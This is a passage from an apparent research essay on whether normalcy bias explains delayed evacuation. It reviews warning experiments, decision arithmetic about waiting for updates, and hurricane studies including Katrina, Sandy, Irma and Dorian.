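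The effect of an alert's length also seems to depend on the hazard. In three further online experiments with a total of 767 people, the share who strongly intended to check after a radiation alert was 67 per cent when the alert had 90 characters and 51 per cent when it had 1,380. The shares were 52 and 48 per cent for a tsunami, and 53 and 52 per cent for a gunman in a shopping mall. Perhaps people know so little about radiation that a short alert is nearly useless to them. Whatever the reason, the laboratory result may not carry over to floods and hurricanes.

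The experiments measured what people expected to do, without rising water or departing neighbours to influence them. Bean and colleagues also surveyed 496 residents of Boulder, Colorado, who had received an alert during a real flood in September 2013. Those who had received more information about when to expect the flood reported avoiding flood areas sooner. But the alert had advised people to check local media, so residents who did so were following its instructions, and it would be wrong to count their milling as disbelief. The interviews also took place about nine months after the flood, so residents may not have accurately remembered when they checked the media.

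Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues (2024), in *A new dataset on milling time and public perception*, reduced the reliance on memory by putting a questionnaire link in test tsunami alerts. These went to phones along the French Mediterranean coast on 19 January 2024. People could answer while the message was still on the screen, but because it was a test, they could again only state their intentions.

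The best recent evidence on actual departures comes from a flash flood near Beijing in late July 2025. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Warning and Outreach to Reduce Pre-Evacuation Delay*, surveyed 197 households in the town of Liulimiao. Of the departures, 42.6 per cent came within 15 minutes and 20.8 per cent took more than two hours. Households left earlier when warnings were easier to act on and when they were prepared, knew the route and felt able to evacuate, especially when these conditions were combined. These findings support the information account outside the laboratory, but they are correlational. They also suggest that some slow households lacked readiness rather than information.

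### When waiting is sensible

Even an unbiased person may do best to wait for news. In an invented example, the chance of serious impact is 0.2, and a household counts being caught as a loss of 100 and leaving as a loss of 15, in units that cover money, trouble and danger. Leaving removes the risk, while simply staying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so leaving now is better than simply staying.

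An update is due, however. With probability 0.2 it will raise the chance of impact to 0.6, and with probability 0.8 it will lower it to 0.1. If the chance rises, the household leaves, with a loss of 15. If it falls, the household stays, with an expected loss of 10. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, less than the 15 from leaving now. The update is valuable because it can change the decision, so a household that would stay whatever it heard would gain nothing by waiting.

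This calculation assumes the road will still be open. Let *r* be the chance that the road has closed by the time bad news arrives. A trapped household faces an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60 instead of 15, an increase of 45. Since bad news arrives one time in five, the expected loss from waiting becomes 11 + 9*r*, which exceeds 15 once *r* is greater than about 0.44.

The same phone call can therefore be prudent two days before a hurricane, when the roads will be open for many hours, and fatal in a canyon where the water is minutes away. An emergency manager in a focus group run by Bean and colleagues drew a similar distinction, saying they would act first and verify afterwards for a flash flood or a gunman, but would try to verify a radiation alert first.

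### What defenders of the bias can reply

Defenders of normalcy bias can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that people use updates fairly, since people may stop searching as soon as they hear good news. Suppose, in another invented case, that the danger is real and each neighbour independently has a 30 per cent chance of saying there is nothing to worry about. Someone who keeps asking until one neighbour says so has about a 76 per cent chance of being reassured within four conversations. Checking with many sources would then make this person less safe.

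People may also hear the bad news and disregard it. In the worked example, a household that does this has the same expected loss, 60, as one that finds the road closed. Records of who was caught by the water therefore cannot show whether people disregarded the news or left too late.

To detect biased searching, a researcher would need to record each source a person consulted, what they learned from it, and whether they then stopped looking. Good news can be a sound reason to stay, so stopping after hearing it doesn't by itself show bias. The search is biased if people accept weaker evidence for staying than they would require for leaving, given the consequences of each mistake. No warning study seems to have collected such records during a real emergency. The laboratory experiment on collective evacuation that tracked people as they gathered information came closest, but its participants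 knew the likelihood of disaster.

People may instead misjudge *r*. A household that puts it at 0.1 calculates an expected loss of 11.9 from waiting, and so it waits. If the true value is 0.8, the expected loss is 18.2. The household may have judged the chance of a flood correctly and been wrong only about how much time it had. If people usually overestimated the time they had, that would be a real bias, but one about the deadline, which clearer warnings could include.

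Testing this requires people's estimates of how much time they had left, recorded before the outcome, and the times when their routes actually closed. *What people did during the Big Thompson Flood* (Gruntfest, 1977) came closer than most studies. It compared the actions of survivors and the dead, and of people with and without warnings, in a Colorado canyon. The comparison can link survival to what people did, but it can't show how long the dead thought they had. The Boulder survey asked about perceived time, but only how long people thought they had before they should check local media. A questionnaire like the French one, given after a real alert to people who had reached safety, could ask how many minutes they had expected to have, but they would already know how the flood turned out.

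## Do people who stay underestimate the danger? Hurricanes and Katrina

Hurricanes are a good test of whether people who stay misjudge the danger, because forecasters see them coming days ahead and researchers have studied many of them. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, combined 38 studies of what people did after real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of what people expected to do in an imagined hurricane. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received official warnings, lived in a mobile home or a risk area, noticed environmental or social cues, or expected severe personal impacts. Demographic characteristics had weaker effects.

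An earlier version of the analysis, published by Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, covered 35 studies of real hurricanes and left out mobile homes. It gives these averages:

| Factor | Average correlation with leaving | Studies with a significant result in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 14 of 16 |
| Seeing others leave | 0.32 | 8 of 8 |
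| Expecting death or injury | 0.22 | 3 of 6 |
| Expecting storm-surge damage | 0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 16 of 19 |
| Expecting wind damage | 0.14 | 6 of 8 |
| Owning one's home | −0.10 | 13 of 25 |
| Being female | 0.08 | 10 of 21 |
| Previous hurricane experience | 0.02 | 4 of 17 |

These effects are modest. If half of all households expected someone to be hurt, and half of all households left, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that 61 per cent of those expecting an injury left, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Many people leave without expecting injury or stay despite expecting it.

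Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, reviewed 83 papers and also found that people who perceive more risk are more likely to leave. They gave more weight to demographic differences, such as their finding that women evacuate more often than men. The two reviews are compatible because Thompson and colleagues recorded which links researchers had found, not the average size of those links. A correlation of 0.08 can be real but explain very little.

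Expected harm would predict leaving whether people who stay underestimate the danger, as normalcy bias implies, or correctly expect little harm because they live in solid houses on high ground. People may also stay because they doubt that the road is any safer than the house. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, which used a hypothetical hurricane, one of the two best predictors of intending to leave was the belief that leaving would reduce the chance of being hurt.

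People's expectations follow their real exposure to some extent. Huang surveyed 1,277 households after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and those further inland expected less damage from surge and flooding, with a correlation of 0.43. But a correlation shows only that people rank the danger roughly correctly. It would be the same if every household had halved its estimate. To find out whether people underestimate the danger, researchers have to compare people's estimates with the risk they actually face.

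### Beliefs compared with the actual danger

*Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018) combines telephone surveys from Hurricanes Earl (2010), Irene (2011), Isaac (2012) and Sandy (2012). Interviewers called coastal residents two or three days before each storm's expected closest approach, when the outcome was still unknown.

Robert Meyer, one of the researchers, had already analysed the two 2012 storms, Isaac and Sandy, with other colleagues. On average, residents thought hurricane-force winds were about five times as likely as the scientific estimates implied. This counts against normalcy bias, because people who mistake a hurricane for ordinary weather should underestimate the chance of such winds. Yet only 13 per cent of the people threatened by Isaac and 17 per cent of those threatened by Sandy expected any personal harm.

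The low expectation of harm looks more like optimism bias, but it may not have been an error. Most people who live through a hurricane are not hurt, and the surveys did not compare each person's answer with the chance of injury at their address.

A clearer mistake was to fear wind more than water. Water was the main danger in all four storms, but before Earl 79 per cent of respondents were most concerned about wind and only 6 per cent about flooding. During Isaac, 40 per cent of those living within 500 feet of water thought wind was their main risk. Milch and colleagues partly blame the warnings, because the one-to-five hurricane scale measures wind but not storm surge. Residents who underestimated the danger from water may therefore have understood the official information correctly.

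Intentions to leave also fell for reasons that have little to do with disbelief. Before officials ordered evacuations for Sandy, almost 60 per cent of people in threatened areas said they would leave if ordered. After the orders came, fewer than 40 per cent said they intended to leave. Milch and colleagues think the trouble of leaving had become more vivid. People who had already left could not answer their home telephones, which would lower the second figure, but the researchers noticed no drop in the number of people at home.

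Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida for several days in 2019 before turning away. During the threat, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas and compared their estimates of the yearly flood risk at home with official flood maps. By their count, 14 per cent of residents underestimated the risk, 60 per cent were right and 26 per cent overestimated it.

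The residents were probably less well informed than these totals suggest. Among those inside the zone with at least a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year, 81 per cent put their risk at that level or higher, but so did 79 per cent of those outside it. Since the answers were so similar, whether people were right depended largely on where they lived. About a fifth of those inside the zone underestimated their risk, and nearly four fifths of those outside overestimated it. It looks as though people didn't know which zone they lived in, rather than tending to believe they were safe. However, the researchers used ZIP codes to place people in zones, which may have obscured a real difference between the two groups.

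More than half of the respondents also overestimated how much a flood would cost them. However, de Wolf and colleagues compared their estimates with damage modelled from the track Dorian eventually took. This is unfair to the respondents, because anyone who had planned for the forecast landfall would count as too pessimistic.

One result from the Dorian survey gives more support to normalcy bias. Although 92 per cent of respondents had heard of the hurricane, one in four did not know that they lived in an area it could affect, so they had not personalized the threat. They may have assumed that the storm would go elsewhere or misread the forecast map, and the survey does not show which.

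*Collecting longitudinal perishable social science observations* describes repeated surveys of the same people during hurricanes Laura and Marco in 2020, Henri in 2021 and Ian in 2022. People updated their perceptions and behaviour as the threat changed. This counts against persistent disbelief as the usual response, but not against biased interpretation of the threat.

### Leaving from outside the danger area

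More than six million people evacuated because of Hurricane Irma in September 2017 (Wong, Shaheen and Walker, 2018, *Understanding Evacuee Behavior*). The psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and her team surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before landfall, and again four to six weeks afterwards. Dambroski's *Evacuation decision-making* reports their preliminary results. Almost half of those who evacuated lived outside the areas under a mandatory order. Of the people who lived in a mandatory zone, fewer than a third seemed to have judged their status correctly.

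People's own sense of risk was still the best predictor of whether they left. That sense depended on how much news they had followed and whether they had suffered losses in an earlier hurricane, rather than on what emergency agencies advised. Many people therefore acted sensibly on a mistaken idea of their risk.

When people outside the risk area leave, researchers call it shadow evacuation. It was extreme before Hurricane Rita, which struck near the border of Texas and Louisiana less than a month after Katrina. In the inland counties that Huang surveyed near the landfall, 78 per cent of households left. In inland Harris County, which includes most of Houston, 36 per cent left after Houston's mayor urged everyone who had ever been flooded to go. Shadow evacuation can be dangerous because the extra traffic may trap people trying to leave the coast.

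Some of these evacuees had good reasons to leave. Mobile homes are unsafe in high wind even well outside the surge zone, and both Katrina and Rita changed track late. But if people generally tended to think they were safe, it would be odd for so many to leave without being ordered to. If their estimates were inaccurate but unbiased, some people would stay home inside the danger zone while others outside it would evacuate. Those who stay in danger get most of the attention because their mistakes are the ones that lead to deaths.

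### Does a near miss teach people the wrong lesson?

People on hurricane coasts live through many storms that do them no harm, and this may make them careless. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. They found that information about earlier near misses can lower people's perception of risk and make them less likely to protect themselves. Both professional risk experts and the general public showed this effect, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*.

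Dillon and colleagues consider the lower perception of risk inappropriate. Whether it is depends on what people could have learned from escaping harm earlier. In an invented example, half of the houses in a town are sound and half are weak, and nobody can tell them apart. Each hurricane that hits the town has a 5 per cent chance of wrecking a sound house and a 40 per cent chance of wrecking a weak one. A new owner should put the chance that a hurricane will wreck the house at 22.5 per cent. If the house survives one hurricane, it is more likely to be sound, and the estimate should fall to about 19 per cent. After it survives three, the estimate should be about 12 per cent.

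If all three hurricanes had turned away before reaching the town, the owner would have learned nothing about the strength of the roof, and the estimate should still be 22.5 per cent. The owner might reasonably have learned something about how often forecasts of a direct hit come true.

A participant who hears only that a house escaped earlier storms may therefore be right to feel safer. Feeling safer is harder to defend when it depends on how people interpret the escape. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. Near misses that come with a vivid reminder of the harm they could have done do not reassure people in the same way. This is some of the better evidence that people make too much of reassuring signs, although a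 reminder such as a fallen tree is also evidence of how strong the wind was.

The effect is weaker in real hurricanes than in the experiments. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran, according to Crisis Response Journal's *How near misses*. In Huang's meta-analysis, the average correlation between having once evacuated unnecessarily and leaving was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

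De Wolf and colleagues observed a near miss directly by interviewing 255 of their respondents again some months after Dorian. The average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, which is a reasonable change once a hurricane has gone. People's estimates of how likely a flood was, and what it would cost, had not changed significantly.

Near-miss complacency also differs from normalcy bias as popularly defined, because it requires a history of escapes rather than an unfamiliar disaster.

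### Katrina

Popular accounts of normalcy bias often mention the people who stayed in New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. The National Hurricane Center issued a hurricane watch on the morning of Saturday 27 August and a warning late that night. Mayor Ray Nagin made the evacuation mandatory on Sunday morning, and the storm came ashore in Louisiana at 6.10 a.m. on Monday.

Louisiana's evacuation plan advised people to leave 50, 40 or 30 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrived, depending on where they lived, but the mayor ordered evacuation less than 24 hours before landfall. Residents had heard plenty about the storm by then, but some may have been waiting for an order rather than doubting the forecast. Milch and colleagues also cite reports that people were unsure whether officials had ordered evacuation or only recommended it.

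Officials ordered more than 1.2 million people to evacuate, but Huang notes that there is no clear record of how many did. The best household figures in the dissertation come from two neighbouring parishes, Jefferson and St. Charles. Researchers at Texas A&M University posted questionnaires to 800 households there, starting four months after the storm, and got 270 usable replies. Of the 269 households that said whether they had evacuated, 232 (86 per cent) had left. Leaving was therefore the normal response, whatever the other 37 households' reasons for staying.

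Those 37 households probably stayed for different reasons. Some people cannot leave. Others could leave but think they will survive at home, and others accept the danger and stay for a relative, a pet or a job. Only people who misjudge the danger could be showing normalcy bias.

Huang's data do not show how many households were in each position. The questionnaire covered four obstacles to leaving: looters, the need to protect property from the storm, the expense, and the risk of a traffic accident. It did not list lacking a car or being too ill to travel as obstacles. In the 2000 census, more than a quarter of households in the city of New Orleans had no car. The survey reached few such households, since 81 per cent of its respondents owned their homes, and it could not reach households whose post could not be forwarded.

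Studies of other hurricanes give some idea of how common particular obstacles are. In studies that Huang cites, 7 to 10 per cent of people who refused to leave named job disruption as a reason, and about 5 per cent of respondents said they had not had enough time. Thompson and colleagues report that households with a disabled member or a pet were less likely to evacuate.

Huang analysed the Katrina and Rita households together to see what distinguished those who left. On the questionnaire's five-point scales, each extra point of expected wind impact (damage, injury and disruption) roughly doubled the odds of leaving. Each extra point for official warnings multiplied the odds by about 2.4, even among households that expected the same impact, and each extra point for obstacles reduced them by about 30 per cent. So people who stayed did expect less harm, as normalcy bias predicts, but they also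 paid less attention to official warnings and saw more obstacles. The analysis does not show that they expected too little harm, because Huang did not compare their expectations with what the storm did to their homes.

Thompson and colleagues also describe a study of residents who had faced Hurricane Ivan a year before Katrina. Seventy per cent did the same thing both times, and those who had left for Ivan were nearly six times as likely to leave for Katrina as those who had stayed. This suggests that something lasting about the household mattered more than how people judged the danger at the time. It could be a habit of expecting the best, but it could just as easily be having a car, savings or relatives to stay with elsewhere.

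### What people remember and what they say

Huang's respondents had all seen pictures of New Orleans under water by the time they filled in their questionnaires. Milch and colleagues warn that these images may have altered people's memories of what had worried them beforehand. What happened to the respondents themselves may also have altered their memories. Someone who stayed and came through unharmed may remember having expected to, and someone who fled and lost a house may remember having feared it. Both errors would make the link between expected harm and leaving look stronger than it was.

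If the people who most underestimated Katrina were also the most likely to die, surveys of survivors will make underestimation look rarer than it was. These surveys also leave out the dead who understood the danger but had no way to leave.

Most evacuation research has these problems. Thompson and colleagues found only two studies that had followed people from before a disaster to after it, and some researchers had waited years to ask their questions. Surveys taken during the threat avoid faulty memory, but only 7 to 12 per cent of the people approached took part in the telephone surveys for Earl, Irene, Isaac, Sandy and Dorian. Such surveys also record what people intend to do, which may differ from what they do. In the one study that checked, about two thirds of the people surveyed before Hurricane Lili in 2002 did what they had expected to do. Silver's team questioned the same people before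 and after Irma, which is a better design because it pairs beliefs recorded in advance with what people later reported doing.

The reasons people give for staying need careful interpretation. Huang left them out of the meta-analysis, partly because people have poor insight into the causes of their own behaviour. Researchers had also usually asked evacuees only why they left and the others only why they stayed, so nobody could compare the answers. Stated reasons may also understate the influence of other people. Only 10 per cent of those planning to leave for Hurricane Earl gave friends or relatives as their main reason, but in Huang's meta-analysis seeing others leave predicted evacuation almost as well as an official warning did. A survivor who says "I thought it would blow over" may be reporting a belief held at the time or, as Yamori would suggest, one formed afterwards.
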